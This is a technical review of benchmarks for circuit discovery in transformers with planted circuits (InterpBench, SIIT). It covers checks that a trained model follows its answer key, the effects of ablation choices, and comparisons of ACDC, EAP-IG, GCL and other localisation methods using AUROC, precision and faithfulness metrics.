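If an intervention replaces a letter-task label with a parenthesis-task label, the parenthesis program may receive a "c", which is not in its vocabulary. Anders and Garriga-Alonso decided to replace any unknown token with a random one from the task's vocabulary. They had considered swapping activations only between inputs for the same task, but then the label would never change and training could not teach a head to read it. Using only tasks with vocabularies of the same size would have restricted the choice of tasks.

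They also fixed the input length at 15 tokens for every task. Otherwise, a loss averaged over tokens would give longer inputs more weight. With equal numbers of 10-token and 15-token inputs, for example, the longer ones would supply 60% of the loss.

The training target was 100% for ordinary accuracy, IIA and SIIA. Anders and Garriga-Alonso calculated the final accuracies on 2,000 validation inputs per circuit. They had also used these inputs to decide when to stop training, so the accuracies may be slightly higher than they would be on new inputs.

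Anders and Garriga-Alonso say they did not have time to test whether the neurons had become polysemantic. They did not force polysemanticity during training because they wanted it to arise naturally, so a shared MLP could use a separate group of neurons for each task. They also note that superposition requires more features than a model has room for, so four simple tasks may be too few unless the residual stream is very narrow. A direct test would be to intervene on each neuron separately, using pairs of inputs from the same task, and count the neurons that affect more than one task.

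They had planned to train sparse autoencoders on these models, but if an autoencoder failed to recover the expected variables, either the autoencoder or SIIT could be at fault. Testing individual neurons first would help to show which.

Even if the neurons are not polysemantic, we can still use the models to test whether a method separates one task's circuit from another's. The shared MLP belongs to both circuits, so a method should return it for either task. Rejecting the other task's heads is harder, because they may be spare components that remain active but compute values not used for the current task.

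Combining circuits would also provide more test models without writing more programs. Four tasks give 11 combinations (six pairs, four triples and one set of four). Gupta and colleagues likewise suggest enlarging InterpBench by putting many circuits in each model.

### Choosing the corrupted inputs

Whether a method finds the head that reads the task label depends on the corrupted input. If the clean and corrupted inputs have the same label, patching this head changes nothing, so the method will leave it out of the circuit even though the model needs it to select the right task. If the labels differ, the method can detect the head but may also return components from both circuits. A builder should state which variables differ between the two inputs and exclude from the answer key any component whose activation is the same on both.

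The same problem arises on natural models, where it is harder to detect because researchers do not know which variables the circuit uses.

Randomly chosen inputs can also make a genuine component look unimportant. Anders and Garriga-Alonso point out that nearly all random strings of parentheses are unbalanced, so a model can be about 99% accurate by always answering "unbalanced". Interventions also rarely change the answer on such strings. For example, an experimenter might take a random string of 30 parentheses and replace only its horizon test result with that of another random string. The answer changes only if the first string passes the elevation test and the two strings have different horizon results, which happens in 2.7% of pairs.

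Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore built a more varied dataset. One quarter of the strings are balanced, one quarter pass only the horizon test and one quarter pass only the elevation test. They say the last quarter pass both tests, but that would make those strings balanced too, so they may have meant strings that fail both. Under either reading, the same intervention now changes the answer in 25% to 31% of pairs, and the component that performs the horizon test is much easier to detect.

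How much the inputs differ also matters. For small changes, an edge's separate effect is roughly proportional to the change in its message, while the interaction Tan and colleagues derived between two edges is roughly proportional to the product of both changes. Doubling both changes therefore roughly doubles the separate effects but quadruples the interaction. A very different corrupted input makes separate edge scores less reliable, but a very similar one may leave part of the circuit unchanged.

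Corrupted inputs should normally resemble the model's training data, because an unfamiliar input may activate off-circuit components and make the answer key wrong.

### A proposed sweep

A brief search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that varies noise by measured amounts in models with planted circuits. Tan and colleagues added circuits to InterpBench but did not vary noise. Makou and colleagues vary the inputs systematically, but in natural models. They group tokens by how often they occur in text and test whether a circuit found with one group also works with the others.

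The following sweep is a proposal, not a published experiment. It starts from SIIT models with two spare heads per layer and changes one setting at a time. The first level in each row is the baseline.

| Kind of noise | What to vary | Levels | New training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare components | Spare heads per layer | 2, 4, 8, 16 | yes |
| Constants | Size of $c$ relative to a typical circuit head's output | 0, 0.5, 1, 2 | no |
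| Weight noise | Standard deviation relative to that of each weight matrix | 0, 1%, 3%, 10% | no |
| Shared directions | Width of the residual stream relative to the baseline | 1, 3/4, 1/2, 1/4 | yes |
| Other circuits | Number of additional tasks | 0, 1, 2, 3 | yes |
| Corrupted inputs | Tokens that differ from the clean input | all, half, one | no |

With eight circuits and three random seeds for each, the sweep needs 240 trained models: 24 for the baseline and 72 for each of the three rows that require new training. At InterpBench's rate of 1 to 8 hours per model, this would take 10 to 80 days on one graphics card. Failed runs would add to the total, and models with more heads or tasks might take longer.

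Every method should receive the same prompts at each level. CircuitKIT, a library from Seth and colleagues, would make this easier because it runs thirteen circuit-discovery algorithms and stores their scores in a common format.

Before running any method, the builder should measure ordinary accuracy, IIA and SIIA again. If the model no longer follows the planned circuit, a method may score lower because that circuit is no longer the correct answer. The builder should therefore exclude the model from the comparison and record the noise level at which it failed. For models that still follow the planned circuit, the results would show which kind of noise harms each method and how much noise the method can handle. A second round could combine the two most harmful kinds, since a method that works with spare heads and shared directions separately may fail when a model has both.

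## Checking that the model uses the planted circuit

A trained transformer is only a candidate test model, because gradient descent may not have produced the circuit that the builder intended and recorded in the answer key. Gupta and colleagues require that patching an aligned component has the same result as patching the matching node of the high-level model, and that components outside the circuit do not affect the output. A builder can test both conditions with five measurements, whose order matters because an early failure makes the later numbers hard to interpret.

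### Accuracy and agreement with the high-level model

The simplest check is accuracy on new inputs, with nothing patched. A model that fails has not learned the task, so it cannot be running the planned algorithm. The builder should load the weights from the saved file before testing, as Tan and colleagues did when 21 of their 29 newly trained models failed.

The next check is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions on aligned components for which the transformer and the high-level model produce the same output. If IIA is low for one node, either its components do not hold the intended variable or later components do not use it as planned. Averaging IIA across nodes can hide such a fault, since nine scores of 100% and one of 90% average 99%.

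IIA can also be high because the interventions rarely change the answer. In the balanced-parentheses task, patching the horizon test between random strings changes the high-level model's answer in only 2.7% of pairs. An otherwise accurate transformer that ignored the corresponding component would still agree with the high-level model 97.3% of the time. The builder can avoid this problem by reporting IIA separately for the pairs where the high-level model's answer changes.

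### Node effect and normalised KL divergence

IIA does not cover components outside the circuit. For those, Gupta and colleagues patch one component $V$ at a time and record whether the answer is still correct. For a base input $x_b$ with correct answer $y_b$ and a source input $x_s$,

$$\mathrm{effect}_V(x_b, x_s, y_b) = \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{IntInv}(M, x_b, x_s, V) \neq y_b\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The node effect is the average over many pairs. In numerical tasks, an output counts as different if it is off by 0.05 or more.

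Because the formula compares the patched output with the correct answer, it counts a model's ordinary mistakes as effects. If a model is wrong on 5% of inputs, a component that does nothing has a node effect of 0.05. This may explain some of the figures for GPT-2 small, where components outside the published IOI circuit had a median effect of 0.008. Without any intervention, GPT-2 small ranks the wrong name above the correct one on about 0.7% of IOI prompts, so many of those components may have almost no effect.

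A high effect outside the circuit means that the ground-truth circuit is missing a component the model relies on. A low effect inside the circuit is harder to interpret, because the model may not use the component, or the inputs may rarely differ in the variable it carries. The component's effect should be compared with that of the corresponding node in the high-level model, which may itself be well below 1. In the model that extracts the unique tokens from a list, half of the circuit's components have effects of 0.14 or less, although the model passed the IIA check.

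The circuit for the identity task, which copies its input, probably contains a component that has no effect. The effects inside the circuit range from 0.00 to 1.00 with a median of 0.50, as they would if it had two components and only one affected the output. Since IIA is 100%, the other component must make no difference in the compiled model either. A localisation method would therefore score lower for correctly leaving it out.

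Node effect does not register a patch that leaves the answer correct but makes the model much less confident. For tasks with discrete answers, Gupta and colleagues therefore also calculate a normalised KL divergence:

$$d_V(x_b, x_s, y_b) = \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(M, x_b, x_s, V),\, y_b\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x_b),\, y_b\big)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x_s),\, y_b\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x_b),\, y_b\big)}.$$

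The numerator is the damage from patching $V$, and the denominator is the damage from replacing the whole input. A value of 0 means the patch made no difference, and a value of 1 means it did as much damage as running the model on the source input.

With a single correct label, the divergence is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that label. Suppose $p$ is 0.99 on the base input, 0.60 after the patch and 0.01 on the source input. The three divergences are 0.01, 0.51 and 4.61, so $d_V = 0.50/4.60 \approx 0.11$. The answer is still correct after the patch and the node effect is zero, but the component has some influence. If the source input has the same correct answer as the base input, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can become very large, so a builder should leave such pairs out.

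### Compiled, IIT and SIIT models compared

Gupta and colleagues used both measures to compare the compiled transformer with transformers trained for the same task using IIT and SIIT. The IIT models were trained in the same way as the SIIT models, but with the strictness weight set to zero. On seven randomly chosen tasks, node effects in the compiled and SIIT models were high inside the circuit and low outside it. In the IIT models, components outside the circuit also had consistently high effects, so the planted circuit did not fully explain what those models did.

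The KL divergence gave a similar result on five tasks. The SIIT models did not match the compiled ones exactly, but their components inside and outside the circuit formed clearly separate groups, unlike those in the IIT models. An exact match was unlikely because Tracr sets its weights to produce the right label, not to give that label a particular probability.

The detailed figures for SIIT are good. In 12 of the 16 main models, the largest effect of any component outside the circuit rounds to 0.00. The largest in any model is 0.09, in the model for `frac_prevs`, a running-fraction program. In 11 of the models, every circuit component has an effect of 1.00. In the IOI model, the circuit components have effects from 0.48 to 1.00, and no other component has an effect above 0.001.

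In a later retrospective, Gupta and colleagues object that Geiger and colleagues equated zero IIT loss with a kind of abstraction defined by Beckers and Halpern, whose definition also covers interventions on off-circuit components. Gupta and colleagues also mention two other remedies, blocking gradients outside the circuit and freezing the weights there. Neither worked as well as the strictness loss, perhaps because the models' residual streams are so narrow that untrained components add noise to the directions the circuit needs. The strictness loss made some off-circuit outputs much smaller.

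### The ablation changes the label

All these results come from interchange interventions, the same kind of patch that SIIT uses in training. To check robustness, Gupta and colleagues repeated the single-component measurements with mean and zero ablation. The table gives median node effects for three tasks, with InterpBench's case numbers.

| Task | Components | Interchange | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
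| Detect spam keywords (case 20) | in the circuit | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| | outside it | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fraction of open tokens minus fraction of close tokens (case 4) | in the circuit | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| | outside it | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Classify emojis by mood (case 36) | in the circuit | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| | outside it | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the spam detector, the planted circuit looks essential under interchange but useless under zero ablation. Gupta and colleagues do not explain why, but a simple arrangement would produce all three numbers. Suppose the model answers "spam" when a sum is positive and "not spam" when it is negative. The circuit moves the sum by 1 toward the correct answer, and the token embeddings, which also reach the output directly through the residual stream, move it another 0.2.

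Patching in the circuit's output from an input with the opposite answer gives $0.2 - 1 = -0.8$ where the sum should be positive, so the model is always wrong. Zeroing the circuit leaves the embeddings' 0.2, so the model is always right. Mean ablation replaces the circuit's output with its average. If 78% of inputs have the same answer, that average is $0.78 - 0.22 = 0.56$ in favour of the common answer. This outweighs the embeddings' 0.2, so the model always gives the common answer and is wrong 22% of the time. SIIT would accept such a model, because training never patches the embeddings and the circuit determines the answer whenever the two disagree.

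Case 4 has the opposite problem. Zeroing a typical off-circuit component changes the answer three times in four, and zeroing one particular component changes it every time. Half of the 16 models have at least one off-circuit component with a measurable effect under zero ablation, although the largest effect in most of these models is around 0.1.

Gupta and colleagues attribute these effects to constant contributions, which the strictness loss permits and only zero ablation removes. The mean-ablation results support this explanation, since replacing a single off-circuit component's output with its average has almost no effect in any of the models.

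Their direct measurements of these components are less convincing. They report that most of the off-circuit components with a large zero-ablation effect have small outputs that vary little. Their example is a head in case 3 whose output has an average length of 1.51 and a spread of 0.55. Yet they say that an MLP in case 11 still needs an explanation, although its output has an average length of 1.33 and the same spread. If the head's output counts as nearly constant, it is hard to see why the MLP's does not.

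Gupta and colleagues say the zero-ablation results may indicate that the planted circuits "are not entirely true", but also that the results fit a widely held view that zero ablation is unreliable. Researchers have not agreed on a replacement. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, describe studies that use noise, zeros and means, and propose replacing a component's output with the constant that harms the model's predictions least. This method would also give a score of zero to a component that always outputs the same vector, so it would not settle whether such a component belongs in the circuit.

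Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that different ablations test different things, because zero ablation also deletes the constant information that mean ablation and interchange keep. For IOI, zero ablation is suitable for finding a circuit that includes the decision to output a name. With mean ablation, the model already has the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose which name.

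Miller and colleagues show that the correct circuit depends on the type of ablation even in the compiled `frac_prevs` model, which Conmy and colleagues call xproportion. Positions are the same in every input, so the edge that carries them to the attention head is unnecessary under an ordinary interchange but necessary under zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues had searched with interchanged activations but used the zero-ablation circuit as the answer key. When Miller and colleagues used the answer key that matched the ablation, all three methods they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

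On this view, the answer key for case 4 is adequate for methods that patch single components with interchanged or average activations, but wrong for methods that use zeros. The zero-ablation results are still a problem for anyone who wants a circuit that can do the task with everything else deleted, because case 4 does not provide one.

Most of the models with clean results perform easy tasks. In eight models, zeroing an off-circuit component never has an effect, and seven of these handle each token separately, for example by checking whether a word has an odd or even number of letters. Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the tasks in 2024 and concluded that some did not work as intended and some were pure memorisation. They considered cases 3, 4, 18, 19 and 21 the most robust. All five have off-circuit components that have an effect when zeroed, compared with three of the other eleven. An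 average over the 16 models therefore overstates how good the answer keys are for the tasks most worth using.

### Ablating everything outside the circuit at once

A model can pass every test on single components and still depend on the components outside the circuit as a group. The last measurement is the model's accuracy with all of these outside components ablated together, which tests whether the circuit can do the task on its own. The table compares the largest effect of any single off-circuit component with the accuracy after the joint ablation.

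| Task | Largest single effect, interchange | Largest single effect, zero | Accuracy, all mean-ablated | Accuracy, all zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify emojis (case 36) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Detect spam keywords (case 20) | 0.00 | 0.10 | 100% | 99.5% |
| Remove consecutive duplicates (case 19) | 0.00 | 0.07 | 82.9% | 52.7% |
| Abbreviate each token (case 29) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 74.1% | 89.1% |
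| Identity (case 8) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 63.2% | 63.4% |
| Open minus close fraction (case 4) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 52.5% | 24.8% |
| `frac_prevs` (case 3) | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.0% | 13.1% |

Only two of the 14 models with discrete answers keep perfect accuracy when all off-circuit components take their average values, and the median accuracy is about 90%. Gupta and colleagues point out that ablating many components at once can produce activations unlike any the model normally produces, and they expect realistic models to have the same problem.

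That explanation is reasonable for the zero-ablation column, but it does not fit well with the idea that off-circuit components are constant. A constant output equals its own average, so mean-ablating any number of constant components would leave the model unchanged. The losses in the mean-ablation column suggest that some of these components vary with the input. The losses could also come from components whose output varies by token position but not by input, if the average is taken across positions.

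Small contributions from several off-circuit heads can add up to change the answer. Suppose the correct label beats its nearest rival by 1.0 on some input, and four off-circuit heads each supply 0.3 of that margin beyond their average contribution. Removing any one head leaves a margin of 0.7, so the answer stays correct in every single-head test. Removing all four leaves $-0.2$, and the model is wrong. Heads that compensate for one another would produce the same pattern. Gupta and colleagues trained these 16 models before they began using random subsets of off-circuit components, so the training penalised neither arrangement.

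Case 3 loses all its accuracy under joint mean ablation at the standard tolerance of 0.05, but this result depends heavily on how close a numerical answer has to be to count as correct. Accuracy is 28.9% at a tolerance of 0.1, 84.1% at 0.25 and 98.9% at 0.5.

These higher figures are less reassuring than they look, because the correct answers in case 3 are fractions between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.25 accepts errors as large as a quarter of that range. With a tolerance just above 0.5, a model that always answered 0.5 would score 100%. The planted circuit may well compute roughly the right fraction without the other components, but not precisely. A builder should choose the tolerance before measuring and report the score of the best constant answer alongside the model's score.

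Ablating all off-circuit components together can miss components that cancel each other, as two do in the three-node model of $3x + 2$. A thorough test would ablate every subset, but ten components already have 1,024 subsets, and Gupta and colleagues give this exponential growth in their retrospective as one reason the approach is hard to scale. Sampling random subsets of different sizes is a practical compromise.

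### What to publish with each model

InterpBench supplies four files for each model: the trained weights, the architecture settings, the training settings and a list of the edges in the circuit. These are enough to run a localisation method and score it, but someone deciding whether to trust the score also needs the results of the checks. A builder should add the following:

- **The high-level model and the alignment map**, so that other researchers can repeat the interventions and calculate each node's expected effect.
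- **The ablation for which the answer key holds.** Miller and colleagues list six choices that define one: the size of the components, whether the experimenter ablates nodes, edges or whole paths, the replacement value, the token positions, whether the patch destroys or restores the signal, and whether it applies to the circuit or to everything else.
- **IIA and node effects for every component**, under interchange, mean and zero ablation, with the rule for pairing inputs. An edge whose label changes with the ablation should have a separate label for each.
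- **Accuracy under joint ablation**, for all off-circuit components and for random subsets. Numerical tasks also need the distribution of errors.
- **Results on individual inputs as well as averages.** Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small reproduces the model's behaviour well on average but badly on many single prompts.

The figures also need a margin of error. *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a 2026 paper on the statistics of such tests, warns that estimates from a fixed sample can mislead when researchers scan many candidates and refine hypotheses as they go. SIIT training has a mild form of this problem because it stops when the validation scores reach 100%, which may happen partly by luck. The builder should therefore run the final checks on inputs that were not used to train the model or decide when to stop. If 10,000 independently drawn interventions produce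 no errors, the true error rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. With only 100 interventions, that upper bound rises to almost 3%.

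## Scoring localisation methods against the planted circuit

After a planted model has passed its checks, an evaluator can run a localisation method on it and count how many of the planted edges the method finds. Most methods return a score for each edge rather than a circuit, so the evaluator must first convert the scores into a circuit. Both this conversion and the choice of summary metric can change which method scores best.

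### From edge scores to a circuit

The simplest way to select a circuit is to keep every edge that scores above a threshold. ACDC has a built-in threshold, $\tau$, so running it at several values of $\tau$ gives a series of circuits from large to small. For Subnetwork Probing, evaluators instead vary the strength of the sparsity penalty, since a stronger penalty leaves fewer edges.

A fixed threshold works badly for EAP and EAP-IG because their scores depend on the scale of the task's loss. The same threshold might keep every edge of one model and none of another. A top-k rule avoids this by keeping the $k$ highest-scoring edges.

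Top-k selection can keep edges that have no path to the output. In the `frac_prevs` model, it might keep the edge from the token embedding to the first MLP but drop the edge from that MLP to the attention head, and then the first edge cannot affect the answer. Backward greedy selection starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit. Every edge it keeps therefore lies on a path to the output, but it may have to add weaker edges before it can reach an important early one.

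The ranking of edges also depends on how the signs of their scores are treated. Two heads in the IOI circuit, unlike the rest, push against the correct name, so their edges can get large negative scores. Ranking by raw score puts these edges last, while ranking by absolute score puts them near the top. Tan and colleagues chose between raw and absolute scores, and between top-k and greedy selection, separately for each scoring method, using models that were not in the final test.

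### One ranking, three different scores

Suppose a graph has 110 edges, 6 of which belong to the planted circuit, and a method ranks those 6 at positions 1, 2, 3, 10, 15 and 20. Moving the cut-off down the ranking changes both recall, the share of the circuit's edges that are kept, and precision, the share of the kept edges that belong to the circuit.

| Rank of circuit edge | Precision at this cut-off | Recall at this cut-off | Non-circuit edges ranked above it |
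|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 6 |
| 15 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 14 |

The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate, which is the share of non-circuit edges that the method has kept. The area under this curve is the edge AUROC, and it equals the chance that a random circuit edge ranks above a random non-circuit edge. There are $6 \times 104 = 624$ such pairs, and the last column shows that $6 + 10 + 14 = 30$ of them are in the wrong order. The AUROC is therefore

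$$1 - \frac{30}{624} = 0.952.$$

Average precision weights the precision at each cut-off $k$ by the recall gained there:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k.$$

Recall rises by one sixth at each circuit edge, so the sum is the mean of the precision column, $(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.40 + 0.33 + 0.30)/6 = 0.67$.

The strictest of these measures keeps exactly as many edges as the planted circuit has. Only three of the top six edges belong to the circuit, so precision and recall are both 0.5, despite the high AUROC of 0.952.

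As with idle heads, the AUROC is high because most non-circuit edges are easy to reject. The 90 edges below rank 20 account for 540 of the 624 pairs, all correctly ordered. If the graph had 1,520 edges and the method made the same mistakes, the AUROC would rise to 0.997, while average precision and the result for the top six edges would stay the same. AUROC is useful for comparing methods on one model, but a high value does not mean that the method's best circuit is mostly right.

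An evaluator can cut the ranking at the circuit's true size only when the circuit is planted, because nobody knows the right size for a natural model. The evaluator also has to report precision and recall together at this cut-off, since a method may return fewer edges than the limit allows. A method that returned four edges, three of them correct, would have a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.5. Its precision would be much higher than that of the method in the table, even though both found the same three correct edges.

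### The 2024 comparison

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on InterpBench's 16 main models and calculated each method's edge AUROC on each model. They varied the threshold to build the curves for ACDC and the penalty to build those for Subnetwork Probing. EAP-IG averaged gradients at 10 points.

ACDC did best overall. Tan and colleagues later quoted its median AUROC as 0.959, compared with 0.910 for EAP-IG. The table compares ACDC with each of the other methods. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. The effect size is the chance that ACDC's score on a randomly chosen model is higher than the other method's score on a randomly chosen model, so 0.5 means no difference.

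| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork Probing on nodes | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork Probing on edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |

The clearest new result was that ACDC outperformed node-wise Subnetwork Probing on the planted circuits. Conmy and colleagues had earlier found that the two methods performed about equally well on a handful of tasks, scored mostly against hand-found circuits. ACDC and EAP-IG were statistically indistinguishable, and plain EAP came last by a wide margin.

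Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC is substantially better than both versions of Subnetwork Probing, but their figures support this only for the node version. The effect size against the edge version is 0.541, which is below their threshold of 0.56 for a small effect and closer to no difference than the effect size against EAP-IG. Five methods also give ten pairs to compare, and a standard correction for this lowers the significance level from 0.05 to 0.005, which the p-value of 0.028 would not meet.

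The paper says that its p-values come from the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which treats the two sets of scores as unrelated. With 16 scores per method, that test would give a p-value of about 0.02 for an effect size of 0.742 and about 0.7 for one of 0.541. The published values fit Wilcoxon's paired test much better. That test compares two methods on the same model, and it is the right one here because every method ran on the same 16 models. In a paired test, a negligible effect can be significant while a slightly larger one is not. If the paper used this test, its results suggest that ACDC usually beat edge-wise Subnetwork Probing on the same model, but by margins that were small compared with the differences between models.

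However, on the model that checks whether each token has an odd or even number of letters, every method except EAP did better than ACDC. Gupta and colleagues left explaining this to future work.

### A method that learns from answer keys

The methods in the 2024 comparison analyse each model from scratch. A collection of planted circuits makes it possible to train a network on models whose circuits are known, then use it to predict the circuit of a new model. Tan and colleagues call their version Graph Circuit Learning (GCL).

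GCL runs the transformer on a clean and a corrupted prompt and does one backward pass to get gradients. For each edge, it then collects six vectors:

- the sending component's activation on the clean prompt, and on the corrupted prompt;
- the message that travels along the edge on the clean prompt, and on the corrupted prompt;
- the gradient at the receiving component;
- the same gradient translated back into the sending component's coordinates.

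Transformers differ in width, so GCL first converts every vector to a fixed length. In the version the researchers selected for their main results, it also turns each edge of the computation graph into a node. It connects two of these nodes if information can flow along one edge, through a component and out along the other. A graph neural network then repeatedly updates each edge's representation using those of its neighbours (message passing). Finally, GCL combines the results over token positions and prompt pairs and gives each edge a single score.

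The training loss measures how far these scores are from the answer keys, and it gives circuit edges extra weight because they are rare. With 6 circuit edges and 104 others, for example, each circuit edge would count about 17 times as much as each other edge.

The six vectors include everything in EAP's formula, so GCL could in principle learn that formula or improve on it. However, it had only 25 models to learn from, and they fell into seven groups of related cases.

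Tan and colleagues tried 46 configurations of the network, with up to 18 settings for each. They chose among them by cross-validation, training on some of the 25 models and testing on the others. This keeps a lucky choice of configuration from inflating the final result. The configuration they selected reached a median AUROC of 0.946 on the final test models, while one they did not select reached 0.962. An earlier version of the paper reported the best of 14 configurations as measured on the test models themselves, which gives the network an unfair advantage over methods that did not get 14 attempts.

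The researchers also adapted PGExplainer, a 2020 method for explaining the predictions of graph neural networks. Their version fits a separate small network to each transformer. This network scores each edge from the transformer's weights and is trained to produce masks that preserve the transformer's output. The training requires no answer key, although Tan and colleagues used the keys of the 25 training models to choose the method's settings.

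### The 2026 comparison

For the final test, Tan and colleagues reran all five methods from the 2024 comparison on 16 other models. Fifteen came from InterpBench, and Tan and colleagues had trained the other on a TracrBench program.

In the main evaluation, they plotted each ROC curve from circuits of ten fixed sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the graph's edges. EAP-IG had the highest median AUROC, followed by PGExplainer and GCL (0.946). ACDC and plain EAP scored slightly lower.

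They then redrew the curves using every available threshold, and ACDC moved into first place. The table gives the medians from this second evaluation, along with the results for circuits no larger than the planted one.

| Method | Edge AUROC, all thresholds | Precision at true size | Recall at true size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
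| GCL | 0.945 | 0.534 | 0.462 |
| PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.500 | 0.487 |
| GCL without message passing | 0.858 | 0.381 | 0.300 |
| Subnetwork Probing on edges | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 |
| Subnetwork Probing on nodes | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 |

The last two columns differ greatly from the first. EAP-IG has an AUROC of 0.975, but when it selects a circuit the same size as the planted one, that circuit typically contains only 58% of the planted edges. This is still far better than picking edges at random, which would give a precision of about 0.06 because the median circuit makes up 5.7% of its graph.

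ACDC has the highest precision in the table, 0.708, but slightly lower recall than EAP or EAP-IG. It seems to return fewer edges than the limit allows, so its circuits contain fewer wrong edges. A researcher who plans to study each edge by hand may prefer a short, reliable list, but one who wants to rule out a mechanism needs high recall.

GCL has lower precision and recall than ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG at the true size. Without message passing, its precision drops from 0.534 to 0.381, so information about neighbouring edges seems to help in deciding whether an edge belongs to the circuit. The test was also demanding because some of the test graphs were much larger than any in GCL's training set.

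### Why the order changes

The ten fixed sizes leave large gaps on small graphs. In a graph of 110 edges, the three smallest sizes allow no edges and the largest keeps all of them, which leaves only circuits of 1, 2, 5, 11, 22 and 55 edges. Tan and colleagues join the points with straight lines, so the curve does not depend on how a method orders the edges between ranks 56 and 110.

Suppose two methods both put five of the six circuit edges in the top five places. The first ranks the sixth edge 56th, and the second ranks it last, at 110th.

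| Rank of the sixth edge | AUROC, ten sizes | AUROC, all thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 0.877 | 0.920 |
| 110 | 0.877 | 0.833 |

The two methods tie when scored at ten sizes, even though the second ranks a real circuit edge below every other edge in the model. Scoring at every threshold separates them. This kind of error may explain why PGExplainer drops from second place to fifth, since a method that ranks a few circuit edges near the bottom loses more when the whole ranking counts.

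ACDC has a different problem with fixed sizes. It does not rank edges, and each threshold gives a circuit of whatever size the search reaches. When the limit was 2% of the graph's edges, ACDC's median recall was 0.096, compared with 0.500 for EAP-IG. At a limit of 10%, ACDC's median recall was 0.978. Seth and colleagues similarly found that ACDC did very badly on IOI in GPT-2 small when they forced its output into a fixed number of components. They attributed this to the conversion, not the search. Drawing the curve through the circuits ACDC returns avoids this problem.

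GCL's two AUROC figures, 0.946 and 0.945, are almost equal but come from different networks, because cross-validation selected a different configuration for each evaluation. The apparent value of message passing also depends on how the curve is drawn. Removing message passing lowers the median by 0.020 with ten sizes and by 0.087 with all thresholds.

Tan and colleagues prefer the ten circuit sizes because every method must then produce circuits under the same limits. They took the sizes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025. Using all thresholds avoids making the result depend on a choice of ten sizes, but the methods still contribute different numbers of points to the curve. ACDC and Subnetwork Probing supply at most 16 points from their settings, plus the two ends of the curve, while the others supply one point for every distinct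 score.

Neither evaluation gives a good reason to rank ACDC or EAP-IG above the other. ACDC's lead with all thresholds is 0.004. After the evaluator merges each head's inputs, a graph of median size has roughly 7 circuit edges and 111 others, which makes 777 pairs of one circuit edge and one other edge. A difference of 0.004 amounts to about three pairs in the wrong order. The 2024 comparison did not find a clear difference between the two methods either, so their near-tie is one of the better supported findings on planted circuits. The choice between them may therefore depend on speed. On GPT-2 small, Seth and colleagues took 3,322 seconds to run and evaluate ACDC on IOI, and 87 seconds for EAP-IG.

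### Recovering edges and preserving behaviour

Everything so far measures agreement with the answer key. It does not always go together with faithfulness, the usual measure on natural models.

In the `frac_prevs` circuit, a method can recover more of the correct edges yet preserve the model's behaviour less well. Two of the circuit's five edges carry only token positions, which an ordinary interchange intervention leaves unchanged. A method that dropped both would recover only three edges but preserve the model's behaviour perfectly. If a method instead dropped only the edge from the head to the output, it would recover four of the five edges, with no false ones, but the circuit would no longer respond to the input.

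The first disagreement disappears if the answer key matches the ablation, as Miller and colleagues recommend. The second remains because precision and recall count each edge separately, whereas edges along a path depend on one another, so omitting a single edge can disable an otherwise complete circuit.

Tan and colleagues measured faithfulness at each of the ten circuit sizes, using corrupted activations for the edges left out of the circuit. They then calculated the area under the faithfulness curve, called the circuit performance ratio (CPR), for which higher is better. The table compares CPR with average precision, both as means over the 16 test models.

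| Method | Average precision | CPR |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.615 | 0.945 |
| ACDC | 0.581 | 0.956 |
| PGExplainer | 0.553 | 0.894 |
| Subnetwork Probing on edges | 0.509 | 0.952 |
| GCL | 0.489 | 0.820 |
| EAP | 0.487 | 0.831 |
| GCL without message passing | 0.379 | 0.809 |
| Subnetwork Probing on nodes | 0.352 | 0.861 |

Edge-wise Subnetwork Probing has similar average precision to GCL and EAP but preserves the model's behaviour far better. Node-wise Subnetwork Probing is the worst at recovering edges but still beats GCL and EAP on CPR. Much of this is probably due to the training objectives, since Subnetwork Probing learns a mask that preserves the model's output, while GCL learns to match edge labels without testing whether its circuits work. Tan and colleagues suggest that training on both objectives might improve GCL.

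They also report the circuit–model distance (CMD), the area between the faithfulness curve and 1. For every method in the table, CPR and CMD add up to 0.999, the width of the range from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, as one would expect if faithfulness hardly ever rose above 1. CMD therefore adds no information here, and good results on both are not two separate successes.

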